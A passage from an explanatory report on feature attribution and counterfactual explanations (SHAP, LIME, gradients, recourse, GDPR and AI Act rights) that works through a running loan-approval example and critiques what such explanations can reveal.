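Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit the way Shapley values do. They told participants about a sickness score that is 5 with either a fever or a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and asked them to explain a score of 2. The Shapley value of each symptom is 1. In another story, three men scored 5, 4 and 0 and together earned as many dollars as their highest score, which gives Shapley values of $3, $2 and $0. Participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP's values than with those from LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. This is evidence that the division seems reasonable to people who already know the rules, but not that people can work out the rules from the values.

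The sickness score would rise from 2 to 5 if one of the two symptoms went away. But both symptoms have positive Shapley values, so a patient might expect the score to fall.

Kumar and colleagues make the same objection with a model that has a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, so the feature's Shapley value is 2. This person already has the highest possible score, but might conclude from the positive value that a higher x would help.

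A more useful baseline doesn't fully solve this. If the lender compares an applicant who has neither a steady income nor low debt with approved applicants, income gets a Shapley value of −0.45 and debt gets −0.25. Yet a steady income alone would raise her score by only 0.3, and low debt alone by only 0.1. Each Shapley value averages the effect of changing that feature alone with its effect when other features have already been set to approved applicants' values.

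### Zero for a feature that decides the outcome

Huang and Marques-Silva object to the values themselves, even when the calculation is exact. They look for the smallest sets of features that guarantee a prediction whatever the other features are, much like anchors with 100% precision. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes/no features:

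| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, the value of x₁ guarantees an output of 1 and x₂ makes no difference. If all four rows are equally common, the average output is 0.75. This average is 1 when only x₁ is known and 1.25 when only x₂ is known. The Shapley value of x₁ is therefore (0.25 − 0.25) / 2 = 0, while x₂, which is irrelevant in this case, gets (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25.

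The early examples had only yes/no features and classes, so critics could dismiss them as special cases. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) extended the examples to features with more than two values and to more than two classes, and Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous models with the same problem.

The loan model shows a milder version of this. It refuses anyone without low debt, so income is irrelevant to the refused applicant's decision. But if the analyst explains the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, income gets a value of 0.125 and debt gets −0.375. If the analyst explains the score instead, income gets the larger value.

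In the example with x₁ and x₂, one can defend these values as correctly dividing the difference between 1 and the average of 0.75. x₁ gets zero because its two contributions to that difference cancel out. But this defense doesn't justify the usual reading of a zero, that the feature has no effect. A feature that never affects the model gets zero if the analyst treats features as independent, but so can some features that do affect it.

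Other replies are more practical. Létoffé and colleagues quote one that defends SHAP by citing its record in leading journals and the 2017 paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They answer that popularity can't establish rigor, and want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts such criticisms mostly as guidance for research, and uses the term "explainability perfectionism" for avoiding explanation methods until their targets are perfectly defined. That position is reasonable for a developer looking for faults, who can check a suspicious feature by other means, but a refused applicant usually has no way to do so.

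Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, attribute the problem to the choice of v and keep Shapley's formula. Their v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. This definition builds on *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024). For the refused applicant, debt then gets a value of 1 and the other features get 0. This identifies the reason for the refusal, but the new values are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

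Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates these values by sampling. For complex models, it checks only whether a set of features guarantees the prediction among the sampled cases, so it can miss exceptions outside the sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared its top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings). Average agreement ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which fits most of the datasets but not the iris data. Low agreement doesn't show which ranking is better, because the tools measure different things.

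### Reading waterfall and beeswarm charts

A waterfall chart explains one prediction. The SHAP library's version starts at the bottom with E[f(X)], the average output, and ends at the top with f(x), the output for this case. Each feature's bar points right if its Shapley value is positive and left if negative, with the largest bars at the top. For the refused applicant, the chart starts at 0.475. Time at address has no visible bar, debt moves the total left to 0.3125, and income moves it right to 0.5.

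Each bar is an average over orders, so the bars are not successive steps, even though the chart looks that way. The model's average for people without low debt is 0.35, not 0.3125. The chart also omits the lender's threshold of 0.6. The applicant would see that her largest bar is positive and that she ended above average, and might reasonably wonder why the lender refused her.

A beeswarm chart shows many predictions at once. Each feature has a row, and each dot in it is one person. The dot's horizontal position is the feature's Shapley value for that person, and its color shows whether the feature itself is high or low. For the eight kinds of applicant, using the average of 0.475, the dots are at:

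| Row | Feature is 1 | Feature is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.1875 and 0.2625 | −0.1875 and −0.2625 |
| Low debt | 0.0875 and 0.1625 | −0.0875 and −0.1625 |
| Time at address | 0 | 0 |

Dots of the same color appear at different positions because income and debt interact. The chart doesn't show which feature causes the spread, so an analyst would have to investigate further.

Both charts assume knowledge that many readers lack. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, say that SHAP output presupposes a statistical literacy that domain experts, decision makers and regulators typically don't have. Even data scientists misread it, according to a study that Kumar and colleagues cite. When Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, had ChatGPT put waterfall charts into words, it sometimes confused E[f(X)] with f(x). A reader needs to know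 at least the following:

| | Waterfall chart | Beeswarm chart |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Whose average the chart starts from | That zero means no change from that average, not a score of zero |
| Units | Whether bars are in score points, probability or log odds | The same for the horizontal axis |
| Sign | Whether a higher output is good (approval score) or bad (risk of default) | The same, and that color shows the feature's value, not the direction of its effect |
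| Spread over the data | How large such a bar usually is, which the chart omits | That each dot is a person, and that other customers would produce other positions |

The units of Shapley values are easy to get wrong because many classifiers produce log odds, and equal changes in log odds don't produce equal changes in probability. A Shapley value of 1 can mean a rise in probability from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%.

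## Counterfactual explanations and the people a decision affects

An applicant who is refused a loan usually wants to know what she could change, and feature weights are a poor guide to that. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to her data that would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions without describing how the model works. In their example, a lender tells someone with an annual income of £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000.

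Wachter and colleagues wanted people to use counterfactual explanations to understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. Contesting a decision can be as simple as finding a mistake. If a lender tells an applicant that the loan would have been approved with an income of £45,000, and the applicant already earns that much, the lender's records are wrong. Wachter and colleagues also wanted organizations to provide counterfactuals for favorable decisions and for decisions in which a human took part, which went further than the law required.

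### Searching for the nearest approved applicant

The method looks for the smallest change to a person's data that produces the desired output:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of [ λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

- x is the person's real data and x′ is an altered version.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output the person wants.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the real and the altered data.
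- λ sets how much it matters to reach y′. The analyst solves for x′, increases λ and solves again, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

Software that trains a model by adjusting its weights on fixed data can also search for counterfactual explanations if the analyst holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data instead. For a closed model, the analyst has to submit altered cases and compare the outputs.

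Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a sensible first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person's value for feature k lies from the median. Dividing by it makes a change of a given size count less in features that vary more. Summing absolute rather than squared differences tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features.

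In the loan model, if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, every feature has a MAD of 0.5, so changing one feature adds 2 to the search's objective. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. The refused applicant has a steady income but not low debt. If her data stay the same, the objective is λ, because she is one unit away from approval. If she is given low debt, she is approved and the objective is 2. Once λ exceeds 2, the search returns low debt, which raises her score from 0.5 to 0.9.

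Small choices in the set-up can make this search fail. Suppose the lender used scores and set the target y′ to its threshold of 0.6. No applicant scores exactly 0.6, and her current score of 0.5 is closer to 0.6 than a score of 0.9 is, so the search would return her own application unchanged. If 80% of applicants had a steady income, the MAD of that feature would be zero, so the distance formula would divide by zero.

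Wachter and colleagues show why the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search set one student's race, which the data codes as 0 or 1, to 0.3. When they allowed only 0 or 1 for race, the search gave another student a grade-point average of −1.6. With the distance above, earlier grades stayed the same and the answers became readable. For example, one student's slightly above-average prediction would have been average if the student had scored 34 instead of 39 on the exam.

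For both Black students in the example, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But a model may still use race even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because each counterfactual describes only one way to change the outcome.

### Why SHAP gave her debt a zero

SHAP gave the refused applicant's steady income a value of 0.3 and her debt a value of 0 when the baseline was an applicant with every feature set to zero. Yet lowering her debt is the only single change that would get her the loan. Both results are correct because SHAP compares her with the baseline applicant, while the counterfactual explanation compares her with an otherwise identical applicant who has less debt.

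Neither the applicant nor the baseline applicant has low debt, so the SHAP calculation never includes the score of an applicant who does. The counterfactual explanation compares her with an applicant who has low debt and scores 0.9.

The counterfactual is incomplete too, since it would not show her that low debt helps her so much only because she also has a steady income.

### Changes a person could make

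The nearest approved case is not always useful, so analysts add requirements. They want x′ to be plausible, meaning that such a person could exist, and feasible, meaning that this applicant could get there from where she is. They may also want several diverse answers instead of one. With the first two requirements, the problem becomes:

minimize d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.6, x′ plausible, and x′ reachable from x

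Wachter and colleagues consider plausibility at least as important as closeness. They did not think counterfactuals were reliable enough to explain image classifiers, because changes too small for people to notice can reverse a classification. This seems to happen because the altered images lie slightly outside the range of real ones. For tabular data, an analyst can keep each value within the range found in the training data, as Wachter and colleagues did with a model that estimates diabetes risk.

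One of the resulting explanations was that a woman would have a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a test were 154.3. The value is plausible, but she cannot simply set her insulin to it. *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (Alkhateeb and Solaiman, 2025) mentions worse cases, in which the advice is to change one's age or race. An analyst can prevent those by fixing such features. Features that change together are harder to deal with. If the refused applicant clears her debt by leaving a permanent job for better-paid casual work, she loses her steady income and her score falls from 0.5 to 0.3, although she did what the explanation suggested.

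Predicting such side effects requires a causal model of people's lives. Wachter and colleagues chose not to use one because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also argue that it is reasonable to treat features as independent when someone is checking their records, since a clerical error in one field doesn't alter the others. This is a good defense of using counterfactuals to contest a decision, but a weaker defense of using them to give advice.

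One way to get diverse counterfactuals is to start the search from different random points and keep the different solutions. This doesn't help the refused applicant, because the lender approves only people with a steady income and low debt. A program that had to return two answers would return low debt, and low debt with a recent move. If she can't reduce her debt, no feasible counterfactual exists, and the lender should tell her that.

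Larger models can have too many counterfactual explanations. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used a credit dataset with 20 features and a common type of black-box model, and found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Nobody would read them all, so the lender has to choose which to give. Which one is closest to the person's actual data depends on how distance is measured, and even Wachter and colleagues think the closest may not be the most helpful.

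### When the lender replaces the model

Recourse is the ability to get a better decision by changing one's circumstances. Those changes take time, and a counterfactual explanation holds only for the model it was generated from, so it may no longer apply if the model changes in the meantime.

For example, an applicant with neither a steady income (I) nor low debt (L) applies to a lender that computes the score as 0.2 + 0.3·I + 0.4·L. She scores 0.2, and the lender truthfully tells her that low debt would raise her score to 0.6 and get her the loan. She spends a year paying off her debt. Meanwhile, the lender switches to the loan model used so far in this report, in which low debt adds little to the score without a steady income. She now scores 0.3, and the lender refuses her again.

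Bordt and colleagues give an idea of how often this could happen. For a typical person in the credit data, they generated counterfactuals for a gradient boosted tree and tried them on a logistic regression that had reached the same decision about that person. Fewer than half still worked. The figure is only a rough guide, because two types of model trained on the same data differ from one model before and after an update. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similar error rate had none.

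A lender could promise to honor its explanation for a fixed period. Without such a promise, the applicant carries the risk that the model will change.

### Evidence that people understand them

Researchers often recommend counterfactual explanations for lay people. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) match methods to four groups: developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects, the people a decision affects. They consider counterfactuals suitable for everyone except developers, because counterfactuals link an input to an outcome and an alternative. They suggest LIME, SHAP and gradient methods for developers and validators. Alkhateeb and Solaiman also rate counterfactuals highly suitable for lay users, and LIME poorly suited.

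Neither recommendation is based on an experiment in which lay people used counterfactuals. Dhar and colleagues illustrate their framework with an imagined case. Alkhateeb and Solaiman surveyed 106 social media users, of whom 50% preferred a simple explanation and 26% wanted a detailed one, but these preferences don't show how well users would understand either kind. They were planning a trial with 30 users of X. They also report criticism that people may not perceive counterfactuals as intended. Their own design for non-technical users turns LIME's output into plain language instead of offering counterfactuals.

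An experiment would have to test separately whether people know what to change and whether they can predict the model. In the loan example, a participant who reads that the refused applicant would have got the loan with low debt can correctly say what the applicant should do. But when asked to predict the model's decisions for other people, the same participant might reasonably apply the rule "approve if debt is low", which across all applicants does no better than predicting refusal every time.

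The choice of example matters just as much. For an applicant with neither a steady income nor low debt, the counterfactual has to change both features. A participant who sees this counterfactual and concludes that the lender requires both would predict all eight decisions correctly. Two experiments with the same model and type of explanation but different examples could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how well people understand the model.

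### What European law entitles a person to know

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations that make automated decisions about people to give those people "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require this information in advance, and Article 15 lets a person ask for it at any time, including after the decision. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person has consented. The person can then demand human intervention and contest the result.

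For years lawyers disagreed about whether these provisions together create a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions one in Recital 71, but Bordt and colleagues point out that recitals, unlike articles, are not binding. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that no binding right existed.

The Court of Justice of the European Union resolved much of this on February 27, 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). As SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied" that would let her understand which of her personal data the company had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a list of every step in the computation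 meets this standard. The Court also accepted that it may be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

One counterfactual would probably not be enough for the refused loan applicant. If the lender told her only that low debt would have led to approval, she would not learn that it also used her income, or that the time at her address, which it also collected, had no effect on the decision. The lender could add that losing her steady income would lower her score from 0.5 to 0.2, and that a recent move would not change it. Together, these statements cover all the data the lender holds about her.

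Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, according to *Article 86* in the European Commission's online edition from the AI Act Service Desk. The organization that used the system must provide these explanations. The right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and covers decisions based on them that have legal or similarly significant effects the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 is not limited to solely automated decisions, so it could help an applicant refused by a loan officer who relied on a score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide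 the same right.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the starting date of the AI Act's Article 86 at August 2, 2026. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and most duties for high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, these sections will apply from December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it follows the Act's general starting date, which remains in the amended text that Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces.

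In practice, the right may still be hard to use. The postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that its model does not have that status yet. Under Article 111, which the Omnibus also reworded, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. On a plain reading, a private lender that keeps its current model unchanged would not owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, even after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. Courts may read these provisions differently, but for now a refused applicant has a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

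Even a lender that wants to explain a decision may be unable to. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observes that the organization that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. A lender that buys its model from a vendor can find counterfactuals by submitting altered applications, but it can't describe a procedure that the vendor keeps secret.

### When the explainer and the applicant have opposed interests

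A developer who explains a model to find its faults wants the explanation to be right. A lender that explains a refusal has a different incentive, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision. Bordt and colleagues call the developer's situation cooperative and the lender's adversarial. They argue that post-hoc explanations of individual decisions are pointless or even harmful in adversarial situations.

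They begin with the legal purposes of explanations, which are to create trust and to let people contest decisions or do better next time. A false explanation can't properly serve any of these purposes. But in their view, a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Several accounts are defensible, and the lender chooses among them when it selects the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself.

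In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, four explanation methods produced clearly different feature weights for the same person and the same model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, yet their SHAP explanations differed even for a case where the predictions matched. A model's owner can also make explanations misleading on purpose, but Bordt and colleagues argue that ordinary technical decisions already give the owner enough freedom to influence them.

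Bordt and colleagues also expect little from outside checks. An examiner has to submit cases and see the outputs to find out whether the explanations fit the model at all. With that access, she can test the decisions for discrimination directly on data she chooses, so she no longer needs the lender's explanations. With the source code and the training data, she could detect tampering, but she still couldn't prove that one defensible explanation was more correct than another. Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society is unwilling to give lenders this discretion over explanations, it has to forbid black-box models for such decisions and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. They add that they know of no research on how interpretable models perform when the parties have opposing interests.

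The argument is strongest against feature weights. A counterfactual explanation is true or false regardless of the lender's motives, and anyone with access to the model can check it by submitting the refused applicant's data with low debt and seeing whether the model approves it. But the lender can choose which true counterfactual to give her. With more than 100 available, it could leave out every one that involves a feature it would rather not discuss, and she would have no way of knowing. Wachter and colleagues had already conceded part of this when they recommended statistical analysis of many decisions over explanations of individual ones for finding systematic bias.

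The claim that explanations are redundant also holds only for people who can query the model. A regulator may be able to, but a refused applicant can't submit hundreds of invented applications, so a true counterfactual gives her information she couldn't get otherwise. Explanations may also save regulators work. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), every type of explanation tested significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the theoretical results for the worst case were pessimistic. The paper leaves audits with approximate or incorrect explanations to future research, and Bordt and colleagues worry about explanations of this kind.

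*ExpProof* (2025) offers a technical safeguard for parties with opposed interests. It uses a cryptographic commitment to tie the lender to one model, and zero-knowledge proofs to let the lender prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the model. An applicant could then be sure that a LIME explanation came from the model that refused her, but not that LIME, or the settings the lender chose for it, suited her question. For example, LIME at its default width ranked the refused applicant's income above her debt, and the lender could attach a valid proof to that ranking.

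## How much an explanation can reveal about a model

A lender that wants to explain a refusal honestly still has to choose a method, and different methods can give different answers. For the refused applicant, the gradient ranks debt first, while SHAP ranks income first if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. Both results are exact, so more computing time or a more careful reader would not remove the disagreement.

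### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They considered methods to disagree when the top features, their order or their signs differed.

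The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The last column compares the gradient (0.3 for income, 0.4 for debt, 0 for time at address) with SHAP (0.1875, −0.1625 and 0) for the refused applicant. The first four measures use the top two features, and the last two use all three.

| Measure | What it compares | Gradient and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both methods list | 1 |
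| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both list with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Overall similarity of the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. The gradient for low debt is positive because low debt would raise her score, and the SHAP value is negative because not having low debt lowers her score. Both describe the same fact, but sign agreement counts them as a conflict.

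Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. They used enough samples that adding more hardly changed the results, so the noise that makes LIME vary between runs explains little of the disagreement they found. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 features. On news sentences, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well about large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad hardly agreed about single pixels (a correlation of 0.001).

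On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, probably because only the second pair compares the case with a baseline. The model's complexity may also contribute. The disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods make more and different errors on complicated models.

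To find out how people settle such conflicts, they showed 25 other participants pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. Participants who saw a disagreement picked Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradients multiplied by the input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or publication date, and another third were about which explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because it favors plausible explanations, and a developer most needs to know when a model relies on something implausible. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested using a metric such as fidelity.

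Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found similar habits among 34 researchers and practitioners. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29% had chosen one because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter had not checked whether the method was faithful to the model or had assumed that it was.

A measure of faithfulness could in principle decide between two explanations. But researchers have proposed many such measures, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that having so many leaves users unsure how to proceed. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead makes agreement between explanations a goal of training, which lets developers control how much they disagree. This would spare users contradictory explanations, though explanations that agree can still be wrong.

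*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that even a single method can't rank strongly correlated features in a way that is faithful, stable and complete all at once. Suppose monthly and yearly income carry nearly the same information. Training can then produce two equally accurate models, one that relies mostly on monthly income and one that relies mostly on yearly income. A ranking that is faithful to each model changes between them and so isn't stable, while a ranking that stays the same is unfaithful to one of them. The analyst can avoid both problems by not ranking the two features against each other, but then the ranking is incomplete.

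### Why an attribution can be no better than a guess

People usually want an attribution in order to work out something else, such as whether a higher income would help, or whether the model responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of the most popular methods can't reliably answer such questions. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

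- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The problem already appears in a model with a single feature. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, the applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline is someone who earns $20,000. By completeness, the attribution for income must equal the difference between their scores. Here are four possible models:

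| Model | Score at $20,000 | Score at $50,000 | Effect of a small raise on her score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | Rises | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | Falls | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | Rises | −0.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | Rises | 0 |

Models A and B produce the same attribution, although a raise would help her under one model and hurt her under the other. Models A, C and D can behave identically around $50,000 and still produce a positive, a negative and a zero attribution.

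Bilodeau and colleagues show that this holds in general. For any behavior near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both, because its outputs far from her can be adjusted to produce that attribution. A user's rule for inferring from attributions whether a model rises or falls with the feature has one success rate for rising models and another for falling ones. In the worst case over all the models the user can't exclude, the two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves with 0.5 for each.

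The proof applies only to classes of models rich enough to include functions made of several linear pieces, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent. It doesn't apply to linear models, in which a feature has the same effect everywhere, or to the small loan model, whose features have only two values each.

Because training may rarely produce the worst case, the researchers also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they describe how a model behaves near a given input and the test made only small changes. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every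 method was close to guessing. The failure described by the theorem therefore also occurs in trained networks, although eight small datasets are not enough to establish how often SHAP fails in commercial use.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorem shows that such a conclusion needs further evidence.

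That evidence can be simple to get. The gradient is reliable for extremely small changes, and for larger ones an analyst can change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the analyst wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. By the paper's formula, five random trials have a 92% chance of finding such an effect and never raise a false alarm. The number of trials needed rises quickly when more features change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

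### What makes an explanation informative

Bilodeau's theorem leaves open whether an attribution might at least help with some other question. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation rules out anything at all about a model's other predictions. Their definition starts from what the recipient already knows, written as a class of possible models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. The prediction narrows this class to F_predict, the models that give the applicant the same score. The explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the models that would also give her the same explanation. An explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample S of other cases,

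Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

where F|S is the set of all combinations of predictions that the models in F can produce for the cases in S. In words, there must be some chance that the explanation excludes a combination that was possible before.

In the loan model, the refused applicant who is told "low debt would have led to approval" learns that the lender approves applicants with a steady income, low debt and a long time at the address. They make up one in eight applicants if all eight kinds are equally common. But if the model used twenty features measured to many decimal places, no other applicant would match the altered data exactly, and a sufficiently complicated model could refuse everyone who differed from it slightly.

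| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose gradient is limited and changes only gradually |
| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with less than 100% precision | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of unlimited depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
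| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

An anchor with 100% precision and a counterfactual proven to be the nearest are informative even for very complicated models, because each describes the model's behavior across a whole region of inputs. For example, if a counterfactual is the nearest approved applicant to a woman whom a lender refused, the lender refuses everyone closer to her. Ordinary software guarantees neither, since it accepts anchors with less than perfect precision and returns a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest.

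Günther and colleagues show that in cases where a single explanation is uninformative, any finite number of explanations is also uninformative. This is a problem for analysts who average many SHAP charts to get a picture of the whole model.

These results concern what a recipient can conclude with certainty. A developer who uses a SHAP chart as a hint about where to look for a fault loses little if the hint is wrong, and the researchers accept this use. Decision trees used in practice also have limited depth, but this helps only recipients who know the limit. A lender could therefore improve an explanation by also stating, for example, how fast the model's output can change. Even then, the standard for an informative explanation is low, since it only has to exclude a single possibility in a tiny region.

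### Suppressor variables

An attribution can describe a model correctly and still mislead an expert about the world. Suppose a blood test should give 1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, but the machine adds an error of 2 or −2. The machine also measures a blank sample, and that reading is only the error.

| Patient | Error | Blood reading | Blank reading | Blood minus blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
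| Sick | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sick | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Healthy | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Healthy | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The blank reading is unrelated to the disease, because it is 2 for half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones. The blood reading alone, with any single cutoff, classifies at most three of the four patients correctly. A model that subtracts the blank reading from the blood reading gets all four right. Statisticians call the blank reading a suppressor variable, which is a feature that has no relation to the outcome but helps the model cancel noise in another feature.

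If the baseline is the average patient, with 0 for both readings, SHAP splits the second sick patient's score of 1 into −1 from the blood and 2 from the blank sample. A doctor would see that the blood counted against the disease and that the blank sample was the main reason for the diagnosis. The nearest counterfactual is no clearer, because it changes both readings by half a point.

The doctor could wrongly believe that the second feature is a sign of the disease, or know that it isn't and reject a perfect model. If the second feature came from a blank sample, the doctor would probably guess its real purpose. But if it were one of several hundred blood proteins, medical knowledge might not help, because the attribution looks the same whether a feature predicts the disease or cancels noise.

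Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyze a more general version of this example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, counterfactuals and partial dependence plots all assign importance to the suppressor, as does the common removal test of faithfulness. In some versions, the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the feature that carries the signal.

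Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome, so by their definition these methods are wrong. But the model does use the blank reading, so the attributions are faithful. A method that measures how each feature varies with the model's output gives 1 for the blood reading and 0 for the blank reading. This result suits a doctor who wants to know which measurements indicate the disease, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know whether a contaminated blank sample will make the diagnosis less accurate.

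Lending could have the same problem. Afroogh and colleagues describe a model that uses age only to remove age-related variation from other features. An explanation would rank age as important even if age had no relation to default. Nobody knows how common such cases are. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that many explanation methods, including anchors, have this problem, but says its effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

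### Whether a faithful explanation would be the model itself

Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations goes further than these results, because it is meant to apply to any method. With the version that Afroogh and colleagues give, the argument runs as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation of a black-box model is a second, separate account of what the model does.
2. This account either matches the model's computation completely or it doesn't.
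3. If it matches completely and people can understand it, then people can understand the model, which is no longer a black box and needs no separate explanation.
4. If it doesn't match completely, it is wrong or silent about part of the model, and its reader can't tell which part.
5. A post-hoc explanation is therefore either unnecessary or unreliable.

Afroogh and colleagues add that an incomplete explanation would need a third model to explain how it relates to the first. That model would be incomplete too and need a fourth, and so on. They compare this to Russell's paradox in set theory.

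The third premise is mostly right. Once the lender has the formula for the loan scores, it can use the formula and discard the black box. But somebody first had to find the formula, so a method that extracted it from an unreadable model would still have been useful.

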